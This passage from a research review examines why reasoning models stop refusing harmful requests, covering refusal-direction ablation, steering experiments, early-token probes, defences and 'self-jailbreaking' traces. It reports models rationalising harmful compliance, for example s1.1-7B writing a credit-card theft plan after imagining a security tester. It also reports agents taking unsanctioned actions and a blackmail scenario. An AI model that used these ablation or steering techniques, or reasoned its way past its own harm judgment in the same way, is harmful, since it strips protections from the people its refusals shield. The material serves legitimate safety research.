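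Other results cast doubt on whether reasoning itself protects refusal from ablation. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, removing a single direction was enough to make Qwen3-14B comply with most harmful requests. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* reports that removing one direction was enough in the smaller Qwen3 models but not in those with 8 billion parameters or more. All of these models can reason, so reasoning alone can't explain the difference. Nor can size alone, because removing a single direction was enough in chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

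An ablation may succeed to the extent that the extracted direction captures what different kinds of refusal have in common. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that directions for different kinds of refusal share a large common component, and that a direction drawn from a mixture of all 11 kinds suppressed refusal broadly. This explanation is a guess, and the report that no method of extracting a single direction worked on the larger Qwen3 models is some evidence against it.

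### Steering with the trace fixed, removed or rewritten

None of these ablations holds the trace fixed, since a model with altered activations writes a different trace. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang and colleagues (whose group includes Meier) addressed this by steering R1-Distill-Llama-8B towards compliance while varying the treatment of the trace. They used 100 harmful requests, all of which the model refused without intervention.

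| Steering during the answer | Trace | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Original | 0% |
| On | Original, held fixed | 39% |
| On | None | 70% |
| On | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| Off | Rewritten under steering | 48% |

The rise from 0% to 39% isolates the effect of the activations, because the model had the same words in its context and only its internal state differed. A second version of the experiment, which used a direction taken from the end of the trace, reached 43%, but that difference is not meaningful on 100 requests. In the other 57 to 61 cases, the original trace and whatever refusal signal survived the steering were enough to keep the model refusing.

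Removing the trace while leaving the steering on raised compliance from 39% to 70%. The difference measures how much the original traces had supported refusal under the same steering. A full comparison would also include the model with neither a trace nor steering, to check that it still refuses. Compliance in that condition is probably close to 0%, because *SafeChain* found that the same model almost always responded safely when its trace was empty.

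When the model could rewrite its trace under steering, compliance rose to 94%, about the level that steering achieves in chat models. Compliance was only 39% when steering changed the activations but the trace stayed the same. It was 70% when there was no trace, so a compliant trace raises compliance more than removing the trace does. Steering seems to work largely by changing what the model writes, which then changes the answer.

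The last condition isolates the effect of the text. The researchers gave the unsteered model the trace it had written under steering, and it complied with 48% of the requests. Its activations still differed from those in the baseline, but only because it was reading different words. It refused the other 52% even though the trace had been written under steering towards compliance, so those refusals must have come from the request itself or from the model's trained tendencies.

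Statisticians call this design a mediation analysis. One part of an effect reaches the outcome directly, and another part passes through something in between, here the written trace. The direct part is 39%, the part through the text is 48%, and the two together give 94%. Even if the two changes, made separately, flipped entirely different requests, they would account for only 87, so at least seven requests must have needed both changes at once. If the two sets of flipped requests overlapped at random, they would cover 68 requests, and about 26 would have needed both. This is the best evidence that text and activations carry refusal jointly, meaning that for some requests either one is enough to preserve it.

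The exact shares depend on choices in the experiment. The reported rates are the highest across the model's layers, and a stronger or weaker push would have divided the effect differently. The classifier agreed with human labels on 86% of 50 responses, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gaps between 39%, 70% and 94% are much too large for classifier errors to reverse.

A more serious limitation is that the experiment used only requests that the model refused, so every original trace had led to a refusal. Such traces can be expected to reinforce refusal. The result is therefore weak evidence about the cases at issue here, in which the model reasons its way to compliance by itself and the trace presumably reinforces compliance. The natural counterpart would be to take requests that the model fulfils, hold the compliant traces fixed, and steer towards refusal.

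The baseline is also odd. The 100 test requests came from JailbreakBench, which contains only 100 harmful requests. The model complied with none of them here, but the same model complied with 32% in the tests of Yin and colleagues and 45% in *First Token Matters*. The researchers here always took the model's most probable next token, which removes random variation, and the studies used different judges. It is unclear whether those differences can account for a gap of 32 to 45 points.

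Yang and colleagues read some of the traces and found that the original ones discussed ethical reasons for declining at length, while the steered ones left these out. This difference may explain why the traces affected the answer, but they note that they did not check for it across all the traces or test whether deleting the ethical passages would raise compliance. The traces might instead influence the answer through something simpler, such as whether they contain a draft of it.

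If refusal depends on both the request and the trace, a long trace could weaken the request's direct influence without changing the model's behaviour, as long as the trace kept mentioning the harm. That would reconcile the stable refusal rates that Wu, Xiang and colleagues found with the declining signal in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, where the reasoning was about an unrelated task. Repeating the fixed-trace experiment at several trace lengths would show whether the direct influence shrinks, but no one has done this yet.

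### Three directions in GPT-OSS-120B

*A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* examines what happens when the text of the trace and the internal state disagree. It steers GPT-OSS-120B, a larger relative of GPT-OSS-20B, and replaces parts of its trace. The study separates three directions in the residual stream. The "harmful" direction reflects the model's assessment of the request before it deliberates, the "refusal" direction is the standard refusal direction, and the "mismatch" direction reflects how well the trace fits the prompt.

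Steering along the three directions had very different effects. The harmful direction shifted behaviour smoothly, though strong steering damaged the model's abilities. The refusal direction separated the two classes of examples best, but steering along it controlled behaviour poorly and made the model deliberate endlessly. This resembles the unfinished traces that Yamaguchi and colleagues saw when they ablated the prompt direction in GPT-OSS-20B.

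The mismatch direction appeared to control how far the model relied on its own reasoning. Pushing the internal state one way along it made the model comply at once, and pushing it the other way made the reasoning circular and full of self-doubt. For some harmful requests, neither changing the trace nor shifting the internal state along this direction made the model comply, but doing both did. This agrees with the result in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, although the model here is much larger and had a different kind of safety training. The study interprets refusal as an interaction between an early sense of harm, the explicit reasoning, and a coupling that determines whether the reasoning overrides the early sense.

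On that account, a model can comply even though its recognition of harm has not weakened, because it gives a different weight to its own argument. This would complicate the trace-swapping experiments, since a trace from another model, or one written under steering, may fit the prompt less well than the model's own. If a poorly fitting trace has less influence on the model, the 48% in *Beyond a Single Direction* would understate the effect of a compliant trace that the model wrote unaided.

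## Evidence that the decision is made before the reasoning starts

Refusal can fade during a reasoning trace only if the outcome is still undecided when the trace begins. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri and colleagues argue that the outcome is usually decided by then, and that the trace mostly carries out an outcome already detectable in the model's activations.

### Reading the outcome at the first token

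Ri and colleagues studied four open reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,500 harmful requests and 6,750 harmless ones, many of which look suspicious enough that a model might refuse them by mistake. Most of the harmful requests are worded to get past safety training, because the safer models already refuse most requests on standard benchmarks.

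Each model answered each request once, and four safety classifiers voted on whether the answer was a refusal. The probe predicted the result of that vote from the last layer's activation at the first token of the trace. The researchers tested the probe only on requests it had not been trained on.

The probe's AUROC was 0.840 to 0.948, depending on the model. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen refused request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen fulfilled one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refused requests and on fulfilled ones, was 76.3% to 87.8%. A second probe that saw only the first word of the trace did little better than guessing, so the information is in the activation, not the word.

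The dip in separation between the start and end of the trace might look like fading, but the measure behind it can fall for another reason. It divides the squared distance between the two groups' average activations by the variance within the groups:

J = |μ_refused − μ_fulfilled|² / V

If the groups' averages stay 2 apart while the variance V rises from 4 to 40, J falls from 1 to 0.1. Such a rise is likely because most traces open with nearly the same word but discuss different things by the middle.

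The same pattern appeared in five more models, including R1-Distill-Llama-8B, where Yin and colleagues found a refusal cliff. The late drop in that model may therefore result from a decision already present in the activations, rather than from a reversal of a decision to refuse.

### How much the rest of the trace changes

To see when the outcome settles, Ri and colleagues sampled eight traces per request and cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. They sampled eight answers from each cut. If q is the share of those answers that refuse, their disagreement is

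4q(1 − q)

This measure is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. Eight fair coin flips would average 0.875. The measured average was already below 0.2 at the 20% cut, and it fell further at later cuts.

An average of 0.2 can still include many undecided cases. It would result if 23% of the cut traces were equally likely to end in a refusal or a harmful answer and the other 77% each gave the same outcome every time. The measure also compares only answers from the same cut, so eight refusals at 20% of the trace and eight harmful answers at full length would both score 0, although the outcome had reversed.

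Some outcomes do change depending on where the trace is cut. Most of the models tended to comply more often with both harmful and harmless requests as the portion of the trace got longer, but GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both.

The researchers also compared answers with and without thinking, taking the majority outcome of 32 answers in each mode. Between 70% and 97% of requests kept the same outcome, depending on the model and the type of request. Where the outcome changed, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with thinking on, which meant more harmful answers but fewer mistaken refusals. GPT-OSS-20B again did the opposite. No model consistently improved on both kinds of request. Still, up to 30% of majority outcomes changed, which is too many to dismiss, and in three of the four models the change was in the direction expected if safety behaviour fades during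 reasoning.

Ri and colleagues also examined traces that switch between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Three commercial models labelled each sentence as one or the other, or as neutral, and between 15% and 34% of traces switched sides at least once. For each switch, the researchers sampled 100 answers from the trace before it and 100 from the trace after it. Between 71% and 92% of switches had no statistically significant effect on the answers, and about three quarters of all switches came when at least 95% of the answers already agreed. Some real effects were probably missed, because with samples of this size a change of less than about 14 percentage points would not count as significant where answers split evenly. Switches that did have a significant effect nearly always moved the answers towards the side the text had switched to.

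This could explain why some models note the harm in a request and then fulfil it. The warning may be one of the many sentences in the reasoning that don't change the outcome.

### Defences that mainly add refusals

If thinking rarely changes the outcome, adding safety reminders to the trace should mostly make a model refuse more requests of all kinds. Ri and colleagues tested nine defences on the four models, three that insert text during the reasoning and six that retrain the model. The table shows some of the results.

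| Model | Defence | Harmful requests fulfilled, before | After | Harmless requests refused, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | SafePath (opening safety phrase) | 70.6% | 30.7% | 21.2% | 49.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | RAPO (retraining) | 70.6% | 17.7% | 21.2% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | PSR (repeated self-checks) | 86.9% | 86.9% | 6.0% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | ThinkSafe (retraining) | 86.9% | 30.9% | 6.0% | 44.6% |
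| GPT-OSS-20B | STAR-1 (retraining) | 26.5% | 71.7% | 44.9% | 14.8% |

None of the 36 combinations of model and defence improved both rates. The three defences that insert text mostly reduced the number of times a trace switched sides, so they did not make the models deliberate more.

The size of the trade-off depends on the test, and these harmless requests were chosen because they resemble harmful ones. PreSafe, a method that trains models to refuse before writing a trace, did much better on easier requests (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation*). With this training, R1-Distill-Llama-8B refused 92.9% of the openly harmful requests in StrongReject, up from 47.1%, while mistaken refusals of ordinary instructions rose only from 4.4% to 7.0%.

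### Onset refusal collapse

In *First Token Matters*, Yang and colleagues call the drop at the first token of the trace "onset refusal collapse". Besides the Llama and 7-billion-parameter Qwen pairs, they tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen pair, in which the gap between the reasoning model and the chat model widened by 100% of the average reading. R1-Distill-Llama-8B also showed a noticeable drop on harmless requests, so part of the collapse seems to come with starting any trace.

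To see what happens inside the model at this point, they used the logit lens. A language model normally converts the activation h from its last layer into probabilities for the next token by multiplying it by a matrix W and applying the softmax. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the activation h_l from an intermediate layer l:

p_l = softmax(W · h_l)

The result shows roughly which word the model would write if its computation stopped at that layer. In the deep layers, "Okay" and "Alright" rose towards the top of the ranking, while typical first words of a refusal, such as "Sorry", fell. In the last layer of the model shown, "Okay" and "Alright" had almost all the probability, at 0.55 and 0.45.

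Agreeable opening words appeared both in traces that ended in a harmful answer and in traces that ended in a refusal. They are therefore a habit of reasoning models rather than a decision to comply, which fits the failure of Ri and colleagues' word-only probe.

Onset collapse lowers the average refusal reading both for requests the model will refuse and for those it will fulfil, but a probe can still tell the two groups apart at the same token because it needs only a difference between them. Suppose the reading is 10 for a request the model will refuse and 8 for one it will fulfil, and both fall by 6 at the first token. The new readings, 4 and 2, are as far apart as before. Onset collapse could therefore help to explain why a reasoning model complies more often than its chat counterpart, but not why it refuses one request and fulfils another.

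Yang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models open agreeably because they focus on the task. They used integrated gradients, a method that divides the credit for an output among the input tokens, to measure how much each token favoured "Okay" over "Sorry". In the reasoning models, the strongest instruction or formatting token, such as "Write", scored about 3.3 to 3.5 times as high as the strongest harmful word. In the chat models, the ratio was 1.9 to 2.2, but the comparison is imperfect because the researchers measured what favoured "Sorry" over "Okay" in those models. If the comparison holds, it fits the reasoning-training explanation better than attention decay, because at the first token there is no trace yet to draw attention away from the harmful words.

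An artificial safety token placed at the start of the trace kept the refusal reading higher at the first token and throughout the reasoning. With only about 4,000 trained parameters, it lowered the compliance rate on AdvBench from 35.0% to 0.6% in R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 50.3% to 2.5% in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. In Qwen3-8B, it lowered the compliance rate on StrongReject from 5.8% to 0%, but raised the error rate on XSTest from 1.6% to 11.2%.

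### Early decisions about tool use

The same pattern appears in a decision unrelated to safety. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how reasoning models decide whether to call an external tool, such as a weather service. They trained probes to predict this decision in Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, using two benchmarks. Before the first reasoning token, the probes' AUROC was above 0.90 in all four model-benchmark combinations and above 0.95 in three. It dipped about 5% of the way through the trace, much as Ri and colleagues found for refusal, and was close to 1 by the end. The probes' predictions before the trace matched their predictions at the end more than 80% of the time.

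Esakkiraja and colleagues then steered the models along the average difference between activations before tool calls and activations before other replies. At the highest strengths, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether the steering was toward or away from tool calls. Steering along a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions, so the effect does not come from disturbing the model in general.

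In its reasoning, the steered model often made up support for the new decision. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but its only tool was for setting the volume. The unsteered model explained that it could not play music. The steered model also noted that the tool did not match the request, but set the volume to 100 anyway.

This is good evidence that the direction influences the choice, but weaker evidence that the choice is complete before the reasoning starts. The researchers computed the direction from activations before the trace, but they applied it while the model read the prompt and throughout generation, so the steering could have worked by changing the trace. One of their results supports this possibility. At the highest strength, steering Qwen3-4B towards a tool call on one benchmark reversed 62% of decisions with thinking on and only 29% with thinking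 off.

### Predicting a refusal and causing one

A probe that predicts the model's answer from the first token could succeed for at least two reasons. The early activation might fix the answer directly, so that the trace has no effect on it. Or it might lead the model to write a certain kind of trace, which then produces the answer. If, in the second case, the activation always determined the trace and the trace always determined the answer, the probe would predict every answer correctly, even though replacing the trace would change every answer.

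Experiments that changed the trace suggest that, for at least some requests, the outcome depends on what the trace says. Imposing opening sentences on the trace changed the outcome, and *Beyond a Single Direction* found that part of the effect of steering came through the text of the trace. Early predictions can still be accurate, because a model may be strongly disposed to write a compliant trace and yet need that trace to comply.

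Chen and colleagues' PreSafe method trains a model on ordinary safety examples and also trains its activations at the prompt, before reasoning starts, to predict whether a safe model would refuse. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the compliance rate was 11.2% on StrongReject and 53.6% on WildJailbreak with the safety examples alone, and 5.4% and 18.8% with the extra signal. Strengthening the early signal therefore seems to improve refusal. But training changes the weights that the model uses at every token, so some of the improvement may come from changes later in the reasoning.

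High averages can also conceal requests whose outcome is open. Suppose that a share b of both refused and fulfilled requests are toss-ups with middling probe scores, and that the probe is always right about the rest. Then

AUROC = 1 − b²/2 and balanced accuracy = 1 − b/2

If 20% of requests were toss-ups, the AUROC would be 0.98 and the balanced accuracy 90%. The balanced accuracies reported by Ri and colleagues would correspond to toss-ups on 24% to 47% of requests. The true share is probably lower, since some errors must come from the probe itself, but the published figures are consistent with a substantial minority of requests being toss-ups. Each model answered each request only once, so the labels don't show whether a model always refuses a request or refuses it 60% of the time.

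The choice of requests also affects how early the outcome can be predicted. When a harmful request is disguised, the outcome may depend largely on whether the model recognises the harm, which it can do while reading the prompt, so early prediction is expected. The more puzzling failures, in which a model recognises the harm and complies anyway, could be harder to predict early.

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, found that early prediction was much weaker for a probe tested only on harmful requests, most of them openly harmful. The models had learned to reason from worked science and mathematics problems and had received no further safety training. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the probe's F1 score for safe answers rose steadily from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end of the trace. This score combines the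 share of safe answers the probe identifies with the share of its "safe" predictions that are correct.

In one of the datasets, about 27% of the answers were safe. At that share, an F1 of 50 corresponds to a probe that is right about 65% of the time on both safe and unsafe answers, and an F1 of 75 to 80 corresponds to about 85% to 88%. So the prompt gave some indication of whether this model's answer would be safe, but much of the information appeared only during the reasoning.

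Probes trained to predict from the first five sentences or fewer also did poorly, with F1 scores of 35 to 40 for answers given 50 sentences later. After 30 to 40 sentences, the scores were about 50 to 60. Chan and colleagues caution that these links may not be causal, but their results still show that answers cannot be predicted early in all reasoning models. Ri and colleagues' results may differ because of the models' safety training, the type of request, or both.

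### What is left for length to explain

If a model gives the same outcome with thinking on or off, and from every point at which its reasoning trace is cut, a mechanism that depends on the trace's length can explain little of its behaviour. This is probably true of most requests to the four models that Ri and colleagues tested.

Trace length could matter more for borderline requests, where traces sampled from the same prompt lead to different outcomes. Yamaguchi and colleagues selected such requests for their sentence-by-sentence experiment, using a cut-off that corresponds to a refusal rate between about 25% and 75% if the outcome is all-or-nothing. But different outcomes alone do not implicate length, since two equally long traces can diverge because they open differently. To implicate length, a study would have to show that it lowers the chance of refusal within a single request, after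 the first few sentences, without new arguments in the text that explain the change.

The distilled DeepSeek-R1 models may be another case of this. Chen and colleagues report that the models' safety deteriorates only when thinking is on, and *SafeChain* found the same. The cause could be the first token, as onset collapse suggests, or the text that follows. Length may still matter here, because the refusal cliff was smaller after less reasoning.

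The gradual rise in compliance that Ri and colleagues observed at successive cuts is the most direct sign of a length effect in their data. Its cause is hard to identify because compliance with harmless requests rose too. Dilution could explain both increases, since a weaker refusal signal would also reduce mistaken refusals. Reasoning training could also explain both if it makes a model more committed to answering as it works through a task. The rise largely stopped at the trace's natural end, though forced extra reasoning should have increased compliance further if length itself eroded refusal.

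## What models write when they reason their way to compliance

Some traces contain an explicit argument for complying. Yong and Bach use the term self-jailbreaking for cases where a model reasons its way into answering a harmful request although the user has not tried to manipulate it. In one of their examples, the open reasoning model s1.1-7B was asked for a plan to steal shoppers' credit card details. It wrote that this was a serious crime, then that the user might be a security professional testing defences, although nothing in the request suggested this. It then wrote the plan.

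Yong and Bach sort these rationalisations into six types. The model may assume the user means well, treat the request as hypothetical, cite possible benefits, guess at legal exceptions, or suppose the answer is for education or fiction. Yong and Bach classified 100 such traces from five models by hand, and the first three types were among the most common.

### How often models rationalise

Yong and Bach tested nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on the 313 harmful requests in StrongReject, fixing the reasoning at 500 tokens. The models gave harmful answers to 60% to 95% of the requests, up from fewer than 5% before reasoning training, when they had already learned to refuse. Yong and Bach call the earlier versions "base models", although most were finished chat models.

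GPT-5 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and any score above 1 counted as harmful. A mostly unhelpful answer can score 2 if it contains one useful detail. This low threshold may partly explain why the two distilled models that Yang and colleagues also tested did worse here than in *First Token Matters*, which measured 37% and 49%.

To find rationalisations, Yong and Bach split each trace into sentences and had GPT-5 list those in which the model understood that the request was harmful but argued for fulfilling it anyway. They checked its output against their own labels for 250 traces, containing nearly 8,300 sentences. Of the traces GPT-5 flagged, 93.9% contained a rationalisation, and it flagged 93.0% of the traces that contained one. For individual sentences, its F1 score was 89.7%.

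GPT-5 found at least one rationalisation in the traces that led to 20% to 60% of harmful answers, depending on the model. It found none in the rest, so self-jailbreaking can't be the whole explanation, as Yong and Bach acknowledge.

In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the trace correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. This figure is partly circular, because GPT-5's instructions already required the model to understand the harm. The models also label 95% to 99% of these requests unsafe when asked, and that result is not circular. But StrongReject contains only harmful requests, so a model that called everything unsafe would score 100%.

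*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a broader definition that includes any unsafe answer given after the model recognised the risk in its trace. On 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a benchmark that includes attacks, 93.7% of DeepSeek-R1's unsafe answers fit this definition. In 57% of these cases, the model decided that adding a warning was enough, and in 41% it reinterpreted the request as benign. Benign reinterpretation therefore accounts for about 38% of all its unsafe answers (0.937 × 0.41), which is within Yong and Bach's range of 20% to 60%. The two studies agree more closely on this measure than on their headline figures, although they used different models and prompts.

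When sentences are labelled by their role in a trace, the label can depend on how the trace ends, as *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes explicit. The paper labels 56,931 sentences from 1,018 traces chosen for being at least partly harmful. A remark that an activity is illegal counts as acknowledging risk if a refusal follows, but as "performative safety" if harmful compliance follows. Such labels describe how a trace unfolds, but they can't explain its outcome. In Yong and Bach's study, GPT-5 was given only the trace, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since a trace often reveals what the answer will be.

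### What one sentence changes inside the model

Yong and Bach then examined whether rationalisations change the model's internal state. They used two directions from the chat model on which s1.1-7B is based, one for compliance and one for perceived harmfulness. To find the compliance direction, they gave the chat model 100 safety-related questions, told it either to answer everything or to decline everything, and compared its average activations under each instruction. For the harmfulness direction, they had it classify the questions and told it to treat either every request as harmful or every request as harmless. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, much like the harmfulness and refusal directions that Zhao and colleagues found.

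At the last token of a sentence, the score for layer l is

score_l = (h_l · v_l) / ‖V‖

Here h_l is the activation and v_l the direction at layer l, and ‖V‖ is the length of all the layers' directions joined into one vector, which puts the layers on a common scale. The shift a sentence produces is the score after it minus the score before it, averaged over the layers.

In one trace of 26 sentences, perceived harmfulness tended to fall and compliance to rise at the five sentences that contained rationalisations. Changes in perceived harmfulness are more trustworthy than its level, because the level depends on how the direction used to measure it is computed. The StrongReject requests appeared to register as safe in s1.1-7B when the direction was computed from the tokens of the chat model's responses, but as clearly unsafe when it was computed from the prompt tokens. With both directions, perceived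 harmfulness dropped at the same rationalisations in the example trace.

A rationalisation might coincide with a shift that was already under way. To test this, Yong and Bach stopped the model at a rationalisation and regenerated that sentence until GPT-5 no longer flagged it. They kept everything before it the same. The table gives the average shifts over 102 cases.

| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
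|---|---|---|
| Original rationalisation | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Regenerated sentence | −0.2 | +0.1 |

All six types of rationalisation raised compliance and lowered perceived harmfulness. Treating the request as hypothetical raised compliance most (+4.4), and assuming good intentions lowered perceived harmfulness most (−4.1). Guessing at legal exceptions had the smallest effect on both.

The choice of cases could exaggerate the contrast. Yong and Bach describe the 102 cases as ones where the rationalisation raised compliance and lowered perceived harmfulness. If they selected the cases for that shift, the first row of the table was bound to show it. Even if sentences moved the scores at random, those picked for moving both scores in the expected directions would show a clear average shift, while their replacements would average about zero.

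Elsewhere, however, they describe the same cases simply as self-jailbreaking traces. If the 102 cases came from the 250 annotated traces, they would make up 41% of that set. The reported rates imply that 12% to 57% of all traces are self-jailbreaking, depending on the model, so 102 is about what we would expect without any further selection. Regenerating the sentence in all self-jailbreaking cases, whichever way the scores moved, would settle the question.

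The test also measured internal scores rather than answers. A sentence that describes the user as a student might lower the perceived-harmfulness score just because the model has read those words. Yong and Bach then used steering to test behaviour. Without steering, about 90% of the answers after a rationalisation scored 3, meaning that they accurately outlined how to carry out the request. Adding the perceived-harmfulness direction at every layer after the rationalisation made the model refuse more often, and stronger steering increased refusals further. Steering against compliance also increased refusals.

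In one example, the researchers set the steering strength at each layer in proportion to the perceived harmfulness lost there. The model's next sentence raised the possibility that the user was planning something illegal, and the model then refused. A model that has reasoned its way to compliance can therefore still refuse if steering restores its perception of harm. But the steering direction came from instructions to regard everything as harmful, so strong steering might make the model refuse harmless requests too. Applying the same steering to harmless requests would show how specific the effect is.

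### Rationalising within 500 tokens

These failures happened within 500 tokens of reasoning, so a model can stop refusing without a long trace. In the illustrative attention head from earlier, a 50-token request would still receive 85% of the attention after 500 trace tokens, so attention decay explains little of the failure. Most of the change came with reasoning training, as the third explanation predicts.

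The limit may even have made the results worse, since the distilled models in *SafeChain* were safer when forced to reason for longer.

The regenerated sentences lengthened the trace but hardly changed perceived harmfulness. This is easier to explain if the loss depends on what the model writes than if it comes from dilution by length alone. A slow decline is still possible, because a loss of 2.9 spread evenly over 33 sentences would be about 0.09 per sentence, far too small to detect when the reported uncertainty was 0.5.

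Longer traces could still matter because they give a model more chances to rationalise. If each sentence independently has a probability q of being a rationalisation, the probability of at least one in n sentences is 1 − (1 − q)^n, the same formula used earlier for unsafe tokens.

The 250 annotated traces averaged about 33 sentences of about 15 tokens each. If each sentence had an independent chance q of being a rationalisation, set at 1.5% for illustration, 39% of traces of that length would contain at least one. For traces of 330 sentences, or about 5,000 tokens, the figure would be 99%.

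Sentences are probably not independent, partly because requests differ. Suppose instead that the model has a 10% chance per sentence of rationalising on 40% of requests, and never rationalises on the rest. The share of traces containing a rationalisation is again 39% at 33 sentences, but only 40% at 330. A study at a single length cannot distinguish this case from independence.

A model can also reject its own rationalisation. In the example trace, s1.1-7B first suggested a mock website for educational purposes, then objected in the next sentence that the wording of the request implied a real one. Let a be the chance per sentence that the model accepts a rationalisation, and b the chance that it drops one it has accepted. The chance that it accepts one at the end of the trace is then

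a/(a + b) × (1 − (1 − a − b)^n)

When a is 1.5% and b is 3%, this levels off at one third, no matter how long the trace gets. The table compares the three versions.

| Assumption | 7 sentences (about 100 tokens) | 33 sentences (about 500 tokens) | 330 sentences (about 5,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance for every sentence | 10% | 39% | 99% |
| Only 40% of requests at risk | 21% | 39% | 40% |
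| Model can drop a rationalisation | 9% | 26% | 33% |

The first two rows give the share of traces with any rationalisation, and the third gives the share that end with the model still accepting one. If rationalisations usually led to compliance, the first row would imply that refusals fall steeply between 100 and 5,000 tokens. Wu, Xiang and colleagues found almost no change over a wider range, so at least one of the other two complications probably applies. There is evidence for both. Ri and colleagues could usually predict the outcome before the reasoning began, which suggests that only some requests are at risk. After Yong and Bach repaired s1.1-7B with safety examples, about 37% of the traces behind its safe answers still contained a rationalisation, so the model can write one and still refuse.

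Sentences also influence one another. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a distilled model that answered multiple-choice questions after seeing a hint that favoured a wrong option. They took a trace that never mentioned the hint, copied the start of it into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations. The more of the trace they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted option, and the rise was usually gradual. If each rationalisation similarly makes the next more likely, there are effectively far fewer separate chances than sentences.

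### Reasons that follow a decision

A rationalisation might have no influence because the model was already going to comply. In Yong and Bach's example trace, s1.1-7B opened by restating the task as its own, the kind of opening that usually led to compliance in Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiments. It then began to break the task down and considered the technical steps before noting that the request might be illegal. Its first rationalisation came in the next sentence. Its compliance score was also high at the last token of the prompt, before it had written anything.

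A model's reasons can come after its decision, as they did when Esakkiraja and colleagues steered models' choices about tools. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with hints. A probe applied before the first token of reasoning predicted whether the trace would rationalise the hinted answer, and did so as well as a language model that read the whole trace. Similarly, *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that models steered towards a wrong answer sometimes support it with invented facts or reach it from premises that do not imply it.

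In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained versions of GPT-OSS-20B to follow written rules, including one against helping with serious harm. They then used reinforcement learning to reward these versions and the original model for answering certain harmful requests. The rule-trained models learned to comply more slowly. Halfway through training, they complied with 60% of held-out requests, compared with 82% for the original, but by the end the rates were about equal. But the rule-trained models preceded 92% of their harmful answers with an argument that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model.

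Models can therefore comply without writing down reasons. The rule-trained models may have written more of them because they had learned both the rules and a reward for breaking them, and arguing that the rules did not apply reconciled the two. But equal rates of compliance do not prove that the reasons had no effect in the models that wrote them, since one model might comply because of an argument and another without one.

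Models acting as agents show a related inconsistency. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that several frontier models took unsanctioned actions, sometimes on the unfounded assumption that no real people were affected, but called the same actions harmful when asked directly.

Yong and Bach used a counterfactual test that partly answers the objection that a rationalisation only records a state that already existed. When they changed one sentence but kept the model and the preceding text the same, the model's internal state changed. They also found that such sentences could lead other models to comply, including chat models without reasoning training. A model already likely to comply could therefore write a rationalisation that lowers its perception of harm and makes it even more likely to comply.

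It is less clear how much the rationalisation affects the final outcome. Macar and colleagues examined a scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail, and measured how the outcome changed when a given idea was missing from the rest of the trace. They had to resample repeatedly because models often returned to an idea after the researchers removed it. Statements about self-preservation, which look like the motive, had almost no effect, equivalent to shifting a 50% probability by roughly 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect.

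Regenerating one sentence in a harmful trace has the same problem, since the model could produce another rationalisation a few sentences later. Applying Macar and colleagues' procedure to self-jailbreaking would avoid this. Researchers would resample until no rationalisation remained anywhere in the trace, let the model answer, and count the refusals. If the rationalisations cause compliance, refusals should rise sharply. If compliance was already determined before the rationalisations appeared, the model should still comply without giving a reason, as GPT-OSS-20B usually did after Khursheed and colleagues' training.

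## Comparing models before and after reasoning training

If reasoning training weakens refusal by rewarding completed tasks, a model should refuse less after the training, even when its traces are short. Some studies that compare the same model before and after training find this drop, and others do not. The studies used different kinds of training, and some of their models refused so rarely beforehand that the rate could not fall much.

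### One RLVR update with eight answers

In RLVR, a model answers each training problem several times and a program checks the answers. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares the answers to the same problem with one another. Suppose that a model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem and two are correct. The two correct answers earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. GRPO gives each answer i an advantage:

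A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The update makes the tokens of correct answers more likely and those of wrong answers less likely, in proportion to the advantages.

To see the size of the effect, imagine that the model only chooses between a correct method, with a probability of 25%, and a wrong one. Raising the log-odds of the correct method by a small amount raises its log-probability by 0.75 times that amount and lowers the log-probability of the wrong method by 0.25 times it. Averaged over the eight answers, the push on the log-odds is

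(2 × 1.73 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.58 × 0.25) / 8 = 0.43

With a step size of 1, the log-odds rise from −1.10 to −0.67, and the probability of the correct method rises from 25% to 34%.

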